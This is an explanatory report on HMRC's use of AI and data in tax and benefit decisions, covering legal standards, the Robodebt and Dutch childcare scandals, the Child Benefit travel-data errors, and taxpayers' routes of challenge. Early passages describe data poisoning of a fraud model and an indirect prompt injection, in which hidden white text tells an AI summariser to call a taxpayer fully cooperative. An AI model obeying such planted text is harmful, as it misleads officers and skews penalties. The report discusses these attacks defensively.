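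**Poisoned data** is training data that someone has tampered with so that a model learns a false pattern. Tax authorities are exposed to this because taxpayers supply much of the data. Suppose fraudsters file thousands of small false claims under the same unusual business code, and HMRC trains its model by treating every unchallenged return as correct. The model would learn to treat the code as a sign of honesty. HMRC can reduce the risk by training on returns that officers have checked, including some chosen at random, and by testing each new version on cases where the right answer is known. It has less control over a language model it buys, because it can't inspect all the training data. The Playbook acknowledges that tools for detecting a poisoned model are limited.

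**Instructions hidden in documents** can manipulate a language model because it receives its own instructions and the document as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In **Decision C**, the reduction of a penalty to reflect the quality of a disclosure, a taxpayer could add white text on a white background telling the AI to describe them as fully cooperative. The officer wouldn't see the text, but the model would read it and might follow it.

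HMRC can filter documents before the model sees them, check what the model produces, and keep logs so that it can look for attacks later. It could also strip out any text that a human reader would not be able to see. The Playbook requires a human to review actions that are destructive or hard to reverse, such as sending an email or changing a record. This matters more for agents than for summaries, because an agent with access to tax records could alter them. For a summary, the best defence is an officer who reads the original disclosure. (If HMRC found the hidden line, the taxpayer would have trouble claiming that the disclosure was a good one.)

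**Suppliers** can introduce any of these problems. Under the Data and AI Ethics Framework, contracts should make suppliers liable for poor security, misuse of data and discriminatory results. Before signing, a department should ask what data the supplier trained the model on, how accurate the model is and whether it performs equally well for different groups. The public body remains responsible for the decisions, whatever the contract provides.

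HMRC's contract with Quantexa shows what such terms need to cover. DESIblitz reports that Vishal Marria, Quantexa's chief executive, told the BBC that "we never take HMRC data away from the HMRC environment". He also said that AI in government "cannot operate as a black box". Marria gave these assurances in an interview, and HMRC would need them in the contract to enforce them.

Keeping the data on HMRC's systems prevents Quantexa from copying it in bulk, but does not settle whether Quantexa's staff can view it remotely, what happens when the ten-year contract ends, or whether Quantexa may take away a model trained on the data. The Playbook advises departments to assume that an attacker could extract any data used to train a model. If that is right, HMRC should treat a model trained on tax records like the records themselves, and not let Quantexa take it.

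### Which standards bind HMRC?

These standards differ greatly in what happens if HMRC ignores them.

| Standard | Status | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Legislation | The ICO and the courts |
| Public sector equality duty | Legislation | The courts and the Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Taxpayer confidentiality | Legislation, backed by a criminal offence | Prosecutors and the criminal courts |
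| Secure by Design and GovAssure | Government policy | The centre of government |
| Playbook and the two ethics frameworks | Guidance | HMRC, and the courts indirectly |
| Code of practice for the cyber security of AI | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| HMRC's AI ethics framework | Internal | HMRC |

The ICO has used its powers against HMRC before. From 2017, callers to HMRC's helplines recorded a phrase so that a computer could recognise their voices in future. The ICO found that HMRC had not given callers enough information or a proper chance to refuse. In May 2019 it ordered HMRC to delete the recordings of everyone who had not given explicit consent, and HMRC deleted about five million voiceprints.

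No regulator can do the same for a breach of the Playbook. The government often doesn't try to make its guidance compulsory. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, for instance, only "encourages" departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it. The government can also rewrite guidance without asking Parliament. HMRC's promise that caseworkers make all final decisions matches the Playbook's strictest rule, but the government could remove that rule at any time.

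Guidance may still matter in court. The lawyers who advised the Open Rights Group argue that judges are likely to consider the Playbook when deciding whether a department acted reasonably. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision (the *Tameside* duty). If a department relied on an AI tool without finding out how accurate it was, a claimant could cite the Playbook's instructions on testing as evidence of what a reasonable department would have done. This argument is persuasive for precise instructions like these, but much weaker for a general principle such as using the right tool for the job, because a department can nearly always claim to have followed it.

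The UK has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but the government had not ratified it when the lawyers wrote their opinion in March 2026. The convention would require effective safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects.

### What the equality duty requires after *Bridges*

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. The leading case on how the duty applies to AI is *Bridges*, which concerned facial recognition cameras that South Wales Police used to compare passers-by with a watchlist.

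The Court of Appeal ruled against the police in August 2020 on three grounds. Their policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, which breached the right to private life. Their data protection impact assessment was inadequate as a result. They also breached the equality duty because they never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

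The police argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not satisfy the equality duty, because people also make mistakes. The duty concerns what an authority does to investigate the risk of discrimination, whatever the outcome in a particular case. Bridges therefore did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was.

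By the same reasoning, HMRC can't rely on a human in the loop to meet the equality duty in **Decision B**, the selection of a return for enquiry because of a high risk score. It has to take reasonable steps to find out whether the model treats some groups worse than others.

The invented model that flags 5% of correct returns shows why this needs a separate test. Suppose 9,800 of the 98,000 correct returns come from members of one ethnic minority, and the model wrongly flags 882 of them, or 9%. If it also wrongly flags 4,018 of the other 88,200, or about 4.6%, the overall rate is still exactly 5%. Members of the minority who file correct returns are then nearly twice as likely to be flagged as others who file correctly, but the overall rate does not show this difference.

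The Data and AI Ethics Framework suggests equal error rates between groups as a measure of fairness for systems that flag fraud. HMRC would struggle to calculate error rates by ethnicity, because tax returns do not record it. It could invite a sample of taxpayers to give their ethnicity for the test alone, or link a sample of returns to another source under strict controls. Either would mean handling more sensitive data to protect the people it describes, and the framework recognises this conflict between fairness and privacy. *Bridges* requires only reasonable steps, so HMRC would have to show that it had made a serious attempt, not that its test was perfect.

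The duty gives individuals limited protection. Nobody can claim damages for a breach, so a taxpayer would have to seek judicial review or persuade the Equality and Human Rights Commission to act. An authority that properly investigates a disparity may also be able to justify keeping the system.

### How the EU's AI Act treats tax authorities

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts some of these standards into law, though it does not govern HMRC's decisions about UK taxpayers. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

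Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation if a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right has a great advantage over the UK's safeguards because it does not depend on the decision being solely automated.

However, most tax decisions fall outside both articles. Assessing tax is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Law enforcement is, but under the Act's introductory text, systems intended for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement. A model that picked returns for a civil enquiry would therefore probably not be high-risk.

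Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are on the list. If HMRC were in the EU, a parent who lost Child Benefit because of a model might have a right to an explanation, but a trader whose tax return was flagged by a similar model would not. The EU's choice makes it easier for authorities to pursue tax fraud, but it is hard to justify to taxpayers, since a wrong tax bill can do as much harm as a lost benefit.

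The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2027.

### Does HMRC need an AI Charter?

Nathwani argues that voluntary standards are not enough, because nothing happens to HMRC if it breaks them. His first choice is an Act on the use of AI in tax. He expects the government to prefer general AI legislation, if it legislates at all, so his second choice is an HMRC AI Charter with a basis in statute. HMRC already has a Charter, but it only sets out standards to which HMRC "will aspire" and gives taxpayers limited redress.

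Besides the explanations, testing and audits that Nathwani proposes, the AI Charter would require HMRC to tell taxpayers when it uses AI in decisions that directly affect them. HMRC would have to train its models on large, reliable and unbiased datasets that represent the people affected, even if it bought the data or the model from someone else. It would also have to retrain each model after a set period, and consult on and then publish a technical standard for reducing bias in tax models.

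The lawyers who advised the Open Rights Group are more optimistic about existing law. They describe data protection, equality, human rights and public law, together with the Playbook, as a "rich tapestry of controls" that can protect people if campaigners use it well. *Bridges* supports their view, because the court ruled against the police without needing an AI statute. General law also covers every department and every new technology, whereas a tax charter would leave out the Home Office and might soon be out of date.

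But this approach depends on somebody bringing a case. Liberty, a human rights organisation, supported Bridges, and his case took almost two years to reach the Court of Appeal. A café owner with a disputed penalty is unlikely to sue over how HMRC trained a model, even if she found out. General law also seldom specifies exactly what HMRC must do. The equality duty requires reasonable steps to look for bias, but not an annual audit or published error rates.

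Some of Nathwani's proposals would be difficult to enforce too. A court can easily decide whether HMRC published an audit on time, but not whether its training data was "diverse". Retraining on a fixed date could come too late or be unnecessary. When HMRC began requiring quarterly updates from some sole traders and landlords in April 2026, it changed the data that its models receive, and a model due for retraining in 2028 could make poor predictions until then. A better rule would require HMRC to test its models regularly and retrain them when their accuracy falls.

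The Professional Standards Committee thought HMRC still had time to prepare, which is a reason to write the rules early, while they would affect few systems. A short charter could require HMRC to give taxpayers notice, test its systems at fixed intervals and publish the results. General law lacks these requirements, and a court could check whether HMRC had met each one. HMRC says it already tests its models, so the main new burden would be proving that it does.

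## What happened when automated government decisions went wrong?

Between August and October 2025, HMRC wrongly stopped Child Benefit for thousands of families after comparing two databases, without using AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on simple division, did far more damage. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a machine-learning model, but an unusually harsh law made the consequences much worse. An authority whose safeguards covered only AI would still have been exposed to most of what went wrong in these cases.

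### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that time. In 2015 the government began a scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. The Department of Human Services devised the scheme and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry.

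The department compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. If the annual figure was higher, it asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't answer, or could no longer find their payslips, software recalculated the benefit as if they had earned the annual income in equal fortnightly amounts, a method called income averaging.

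This example uses invented benefit rates to show how averaging creates a false debt. Suppose a student can receive A$600 a fortnight, and her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. She works full time for ten fortnights, earns A$2,600 in each and claims nothing. In the other 16 fortnights of the year, she earns nothing and correctly receives the full A$600.

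| In each of the 16 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The A$1,000 is her annual income of A$26,000 spread evenly over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit would fall by half of A$800, or A$400, leaving A$200. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 16 fortnights and bills her for A$6,400, though she owes nothing. Both inputs, her annual income and the benefit she received, are correct.

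Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never change. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation that few claimants have such steady earnings, because many don't work standard hours and students' earnings follow an academic year that doesn't coincide with the tax year.

The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes how the department issued debt notices without human oversight. Anyone who disputed a notice had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights, sometimes years earlier.

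Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision settled one person's debt, and the department could accept it without changing its method for everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court ruled against it in November that year.

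By then the government had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had wrongly recovered about A$750 million from 381,000 of them, as The New Daily (2023) reports, and it later wrote off about A$1.75 billion in debts. In 2020 it agreed a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

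The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful. According to SBS, she thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred raising benefits for everyone.

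### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. (It was separate from SyRI, the fraud detection system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020.)

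Civil servants then checked the applications with high scores. Amnesty found that they received no information about why an application had scored highly. The Public Law Project raised the same concern about the Universal Credit advances model in the UK.

In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent had been up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers the tax authority's whole approach, of which the model was only one part. Officials also used nationality to select people when investigating suspected organised fraud. In some investigations they stopped the allowance of every parent who used a particular childminding agency.

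The model influenced which parents were checked, but how much they could lose depended on the law, which the tax authority and the courts read for years as all or nothing. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 and a parent received €9,000 towards it, but could prove payment of only €800 of the remaining €1,000. The tax authority would have reclaimed all €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed only a small part of it.

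Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). An early official estimate of about 26,000 affected parents rose as more people applied for compensation. The country's highest administrative court upheld such repayment demands until October 2019.

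The authority would still have ruined many families without the model, because officials chose some cases by hand and the recovery rule applied to all of them. The discriminatory model would still have subjected foreign parents to more checks if the rule hadn't existed, but a missing receipt would rarely have led to a debt they couldn't repay. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and a later one found failures by government, parliament and the courts, according to BTW Media.

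Parents' lawyers, a few members of parliament and journalists exposed the scandal over several years, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection regulator had already found that the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have deleted them in 2014 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator said that "very little has changed" in government agencies' use of discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

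### HMRC and the missing return journeys

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families.

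HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger information and returned the names of people who seemed to have left the UK for at least 12 weeks. Airlines collect this information before departure, so it shows only that someone intended to travel. Someone who missed a flight could appear to have left, and someone who flew out but came back by ferry could appear to be still abroad. HMRC knew the data had weaknesses like these, and the Home Office had told it not to rely on the data alone.

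In a 2024 pilot with 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, experienced staff checked whether flagged claimants were still working in the UK by searching Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. If staff found no sign of UK work, HMRC suspended the claimant's payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

HMRC began the full exercise in August 2025 with three changes:

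- It moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions.
- The matching covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the exercise had begun.

John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) that HMRC moved the check to streamline the operation. The National Audit Office adds that the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, so it used temporary staff, and the check was too complicated for them. Operational and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

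By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot, using figures from April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a PAYE check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
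| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 |

Marks (2026) gave the Treasury Committee newer figures in September. About 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, with about 100 cases still open. HMRC had therefore wrongly stopped payments to about three in five of these families. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly from Dublin and cross a land border without passport checks, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

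Neither total is exact. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, so it may have cleared some who did not live there. It also ended the benefit of people who never replied, and a few of them may have been eligible parents who couldn't manage the form. In January Marks told MPs that 17,048 claimants had proved eligible by the end of December, but HMRC has since corrected that figure to 12,800.

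The missing PAYE check, which press coverage and MPs concentrated on, explains only part of the damage shown in the table. HMRC's more basic mistake was to suspend payments before checking with claimants. When HMRC restored a simplified PAYE check, it cleared 5,327 people, or 38% of those then known to be eligible. Had HMRC run that check at the start, it would still have suspended payments to more than 8,800 eligible families. It had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants during the pilot, which HMRC and the government's data-sharing board considered a success.

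### What the families heard, and who intervened

Claimants learned of the enquiry from a letter telling them their payments had stopped. One father from Staines-upon-Thames had taken a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. The investigative website The Detail reports in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* that HMRC told him it had no record of his return. Another family received a letter about a trip to Portugal they had cancelled because of illness. Claimants had a month to send documents such as travel tickets, bank statements, and letters from a school and a doctor.

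HMRC was slow to see the problem in its own figures. It tracked how many incorrect claims it found and how much money it saved, but it didn't directly measure claimants' experience, and total complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise. It realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls from claimants increased and MPs began to raise cases. The Detail and the *Guardian* then published the story. At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening enquiries.

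HMRC apologised, restored and backdated payments, and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. Treasury Committee chair Meg Hillier called HMRC's approach "cavalier" and the removal of the check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

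SC Magazine UK's *Data breach claims hit HMRC after benefit suspensions* reports that the ICO contacted HMRC about whether the data sharing met legal standards of accuracy, necessity and proportionality. The ICO does not appear to have announced a formal investigation or finding. In evidence to Parliament, Open Rights Group argued that HMRC had plainly breached its duties to process data fairly and keep it accurate, and criticised the ICO for not intervening. An HMRC spokesperson said the ICO sat on the board that oversaw the data sharing and knew about the agreements.

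Open Rights Group also cites reports that the pilot was wrong in 46% of cases, but that figure includes the people whom the PAYE check cleared before HMRC contacted them. Of the claimants whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot, 39% were eligible, which is still a high error rate for a process that stops families' payments before establishing that they are ineligible.

### Which safeguards would have worked?

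Robodebt's legal basis was flawed from the start. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, and an average of their annual income is not evidence of that. If officials had acted on the legal doubts, the scheme would not have gone ahead. Checking the data's accuracy would have achieved little, because the tax office's annual totals could be correct.

The need for legal authority would not have stopped HMRC, because the Digital Economy Act 2017 allowed the departments to share the data, and HMRC says the Child Benefit rules let it suspend payments when someone's eligibility is in question. Dutch law prohibited the discriminatory use of nationality, though the regulator didn't act until years later. But as the courts read it at the time, the law also required the tax authority to reclaim the full allowance.

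Both the Dutch and the British cases involved human review, but the Dutch officials did not know why cases had been flagged, and HMRC's temporary staff had not been trained to make the most useful check. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. But at the peak it opened more than 5,000 enquiries in a week, using data that it knew could not establish where someone lived. Under the ICO's later draft guidance, many of the suspensions could count as solely automated, though no court or regulator appears to have ruled on this.

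HMRC could truthfully have given its usual assurance that people made these decisions and that it could explain why it had flagged each family. Both departments had also completed data protection impact assessments. Their agreement, published as HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), required each to take all reasonable steps to make sure the data was accurate, though it was not legally binding. HMRC last reviewed its assessment on 17 June 2025, a few weeks after the workshop that moved the PAYE check. The reviewers either didn't know about the change or didn't see its importance.

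The data-sharing board didn't know about the changes either. HMRC had planned them before the board's approval became final in July, but did not mention them because it regarded them as internal matters. The board has since introduced an annual check in which departments must declare such changes.

Good explanations would have helped Robodebt's victims most. The student could have immediately refuted the statement "we assumed that you earned A$1,000 every fortnight". HMRC at least accused people of something specific in its letters. A parent told there was no record of their return from Vienna would know exactly what was wrong, and could tell a journalist or an MP. This probably helps explain why HMRC paused its exercise within three months, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. But explanations can't prevent the harm if they arrive after the money has stopped.

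HMRC has not fully examined whether its exercise affected some groups more than others. Under HMRC's *Data Usage Agreement* for the pilot, the Home Office supplied each traveller's destination so that HMRC could compare it with their nationality and identify migrants who had returned to their country of origin. There is no evidence that HMRC discriminated as the Dutch authority did, but a migrant visiting relatives is more likely to fly to their country of nationality than a British family going on holiday to Spain. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups.

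### The case for using the data

Defenders of these methods point out that fraud and error cause real losses. HMRC estimates that they cost £270 million a year in Child Benefit alone. Across government the annual figure is between £55 billion and £81 billion, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The National Audit Office criticised how HMRC managed the exercise but thought HMRC should not be deterred from using data in this way.

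Older methods also make many mistakes. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error in about half of cases, compared with 61% of the enquiries it opened in the pilot. The main alternative, regularly asking all claimants to confirm their eligibility, would burden millions of families to find a small number of wrong claims. Once HMRC had restored the PAYE check, it could reinstate payments automatically, without waiting for families to send documents.

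These are good arguments for matching the data, but they don't justify suspending payments before warning claimants. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for four more weeks would have cost about £1.7 million, which HMRC could have tried to recover. HMRC could therefore have warned everyone in advance and still kept nearly all of the £60 million.

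When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It also put the PAYE check back at the start, added ferry and rail data, excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and shortened the 73-question form for most claimants. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. The method therefore still flags many eligible families, but those who reply in time keep receiving payments while HMRC checks.

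Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024. HMRC is considering looking further back through people's travel records to make up some of the difference, this time checking that the absence did not come before the claim.

In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism urged the Dutch government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). A halt would prevent another model like the one used for childcare allowance, but it would not have stopped officials from choosing families by hand or the tax authority from reclaiming €9,000 over a missing €200.

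## How can a person challenge an AI-assisted tax decision?

The parents in the Child Benefit exercise had to persuade HMRC itself that it was wrong. With most tax decisions, someone who can't persuade HMRC can go to an independent tribunal. No route exists specifically for AI, so taxpayers use the same ones whether an officer or a model did the work. For income tax they are:

| Route | Deadline | What can change |
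|---|---|---|
| Asking HMRC for reasons | None, but the other deadlines keep running | Nothing, unless HMRC agrees |
| Statutory review | 30 days to appeal to HMRC, then 30 days to accept its offer of a review | HMRC can uphold, vary or cancel the decision |
| First-tier Tribunal | 30 days after the review ends | The tax or the penalty |
| Complaint | Six months from HMRC's final reply to go to the Adjudicator | HMRC may apologise, pay compensation or put its handling right |
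| Data protection complaint | Normally three months from HMRC's last reply to go to the ICO | How HMRC uses the data |
| Judicial review | Promptly, and within three months at most | A court can quash the decision, usually leaving HMRC to decide again |

### Asking for reasons while the clock runs

A taxpayer can ask HMRC why it made a decision, or request a copy of their personal data, which HMRC normally has a month to supply. If a computer alone made a significant decision, they can also ask for human intervention and contest the result under Article 22C. None of these steps pauses the 30-day deadline for an appeal, so it is safer to appeal before taking them.

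Sarah Yaxley lost her chance to correct her tax bill while waiting for HMRC to reply to her. She filed a paper return for 2017–18 and left HMRC to calculate the tax, as the law allows. In August 2019, after a tribunal had rejected HMRC's method of calculating one of her reliefs, she sent HMRC her own figures and asked it to treat her letter as an appeal. HMRC replied in February 2020, 11 days after the deadline for amending her return. In its reply, quoted in the judgment published by The National Archives, HMRC defended the calculation but mentioned "ongoing issues with the self-assessment calculator".

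The First-tier Tribunal had to strike out Yaxley's case because the law treated HMRC's calculation as her own self-assessment, and nobody can appeal against a self-assessment. According to Tax Adviser's *The case of HMRC v Yaxley* (2025), if she had written "amend" instead of "appeal", HMRC would have had to either adopt her figures or open an enquiry, which would have led to a decision she could appeal against. HMRC's software can therefore produce a wrong bill that the law treats as the taxpayer's own self-assessment.

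### A second look by HMRC

If a decision carries a right of appeal, the taxpayer can appeal to HMRC and then ask for a review by an officer who wasn't involved in the decision. The officer normally has 45 days and must consider what the taxpayer says. If HMRC misses the deadline, the law treats the decision as upheld and the taxpayer can go to the tribunal.

This route works well for **Decision A**, the £100 late-filing penalty. HMRC carried out 74,738 reviews of automated penalties in 2025–26 and cancelled the penalty in 48,189 of them, or 64% (HMRC annual report, 2026). Between April and June 2026, reviewers upheld 27% of 30,307 decisions (HMRC performance data, 2026), down from 37% of 16,960 in the same months of 2025 (HMRC, *Performance report 2025 to 2026*, 2025). Either reviewers have become more generous or the cases have become stronger.

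TaxWatch (2025), a think tank, takes the high rate of cancellation as a sign that HMRC has a major problem applying these penalties accurately. That may be partly right, but a reviewer who accepts that a taxpayer was in hospital cancels a penalty that the computer issued correctly on the facts it had. HMRC's figures don't show how many penalties were cancelled because of excuses and how many because of mistakes. They also leave out anyone with a good excuse who paid without challenging the penalty. HMRC issued 8.1 million automated penalties, penalty points and surcharges in 2025–26, more than 100 for every review it completed.

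Reviewers changed or cancelled 33% of 5,755 decisions that needed more judgement, such as reducing a penalty for the quality of a disclosure (Decision C). Review by a different officer gives some protection against a bad AI summary, but only if that officer reads the disclosure itself, because two officers who rely on the same summary will miss the same facts.

HMRC can also provide one of its own staff as a mediator. In 2025–26 it accepted 559 of 1,563 applications and classed 89% of closed mediations as resolved, although that figure seems to include cases where the two sides only clarified their positions.

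### The tribunal works out the tax for itself

The First-tier Tribunal charges no fee for a tax appeal, and each side usually pays its own costs. Under section 50 of the *Taxes Management Act 1970*, the tribunal must reduce an assessment that overcharges the taxpayer and increase one that undercharges them; otherwise the assessment "shall stand good". Lawyers call this an appeal on the merits, because the tribunal decides the right amount from the evidence rather than only checking how HMRC reached its figure.

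Whether the tax is owed therefore matters more on appeal than whether HMRC can explain its model. Suppose HMRC picks the café owner's return because of a high risk score, finds £15,000 of card payments that she didn't declare, and charges tax on them. The tribunal will reduce the bill if she proves that the money belonged to the shop next door, which had borrowed her card machine, however good the model was. But if she can't account for the £15,000, the bill will stand even if she proves that the model was biased against cafés.

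The tribunal can also leave a taxpayer worse off. Eric Walker, a construction worker, claimed a £6,040 repayment based on tax he said three contractors had deducted from his pay, according to RPC's *Upper Tribunal confirms First-tier Tribunal has jurisdiction to amend tax return*. The Upper Tribunal held in *HMRC v Eric Walker* (2017) that the First-tier Tribunal could amend his return to give him a smaller repayment.

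The taxpayer has to prove that the amount is wrong, but HMRC must first prove that it was entitled to charge it. To make a discovery assessment after the normal enquiry period, for example, HMRC must show that an officer honestly and reasonably believed that too little tax had been assessed. An officer who could point only to a score might struggle to show that the belief was reasonable, so here the taxpayer has good reason to ask about the model. Mistakes of this kind can defeat HMRC whatever the taxpayer owes. Jason Wilkes won in the Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Wilkes* (2021) because HMRC's power to make discovery assessments did not cover the charge it wanted to collect from him. (Parliament later changed the law retrospectively, with an exception for some people who had already appealed.)

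In penalty cases, HMRC must prove the failure and the taxpayer must prove any excuse. For Decision A, HMRC must show that it sent a notice to file and that the return was late, which can be done without knowing what software issued the penalty.

For Decision C, the tribunal can make its own judgement of the quality of the disclosure and substitute its own figure. The taxpayer who lost £200 because an officer gave too few marks for helping can show the tribunal the original letters, whether or not AI summarised them. Schedule 41 contains one exception. HMRC can reduce a penalty further because of "special circumstances", and the tribunal can interfere with that decision only if it was legally flawed. If an AI summary left out a bereavement and the officer never considered it, the decision could be flawed for that reason. To argue this, the taxpayer would need to know that the officer had relied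 on a summary.

Taxpayers won 245 (8%) of the 2,910 tax appeals that the First-tier Tribunal decided in 2025–26. HMRC won substantial parts of another 81 and counts them as successes. HMRC cancels or settles many of its weaker cases before a hearing, so these figures don't show how often its original decisions were right.

### Complaints about service and data

A complaint is the right route for delay, poor handling or misleading advice, but it can't settle how much tax is due. HMRC handles complaints in two stages. Between April and July 2026 it received 29,852 first-stage complaints and upheld 47% at least partly. It received 2,810 at the second stage and upheld 52%. A first complaint has no statutory deadline. The taxpayer doesn't have to prove anything to a legal standard, though dates and copies of letters help.

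A taxpayer can then take a complaint about HMRC to the Adjudicator, who investigates independently and for free. The Adjudicator's Office (2019) accepts complaints after six months only in exceptional circumstances. It resolved 843 complaints about HMRC in 2023–24 and upheld 41% fully or partly, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC takes action on complaints after spike in referrals to adjudicator*. The Adjudicator can recommend redress if HMRC broke its own procedures, and may consider HMRC's Charter, which taxpayers would struggle to enforce in court. But the Adjudicator can't overrule HMRC's policy of using a model to select returns.

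A complaint about personal data also goes to HMRC first and then to the ICO. HMRC must be able to show that it complied with data protection law. The ICO can order HMRC to correct data or stop using them, as it did with the voiceprints in 2019, but it can't cancel a tax bill or award compensation. A taxpayer who wants compensation must go to court and prove that the breach caused loss or distress.

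### The score that nobody can appeal

**Decision B**, the selection of a return for enquiry because of a high risk score, carries no right of appeal. The café owner can still ask the tribunal to limit the enquiry in two ways, though in neither case does the tribunal examine why HMRC chose her. She can apply at any time for an order that HMRC close the enquiry, and HMRC must then show reasonable grounds for keeping it open. An officer whose only ground was the score would find it hard to justify continuing once the owner had answered the obvious questions. She can also appeal within 30 days against a formal demand for information, unless the tribunal approved it in advance or it covers only records that the law requires her to keep.

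She would need judicial review to challenge the choice itself. A judge would decide whether HMRC acted within its powers, rationally and fairly, but not whether her return was correct. She would have to get the court's permission, prove that HMRC had acted unlawfully, and probably pay both sides' costs if she lost. If she won, HMRC could usually reconsider her return using a lawful method.

HMRC may lawfully open enquiries at random, so a taxpayer would find it hard to argue that HMRC acted irrationally by selecting her with a model that is merely inaccurate. She would have a better case if the model discriminated, or if HMRC had never checked whether it did. To make that case, she would need to know that a model selected her, what data it used and how it treated other people. An explanation of the model therefore matters most when someone challenges the decision to open an enquiry, which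 is also when HMRC is most likely to withhold one.

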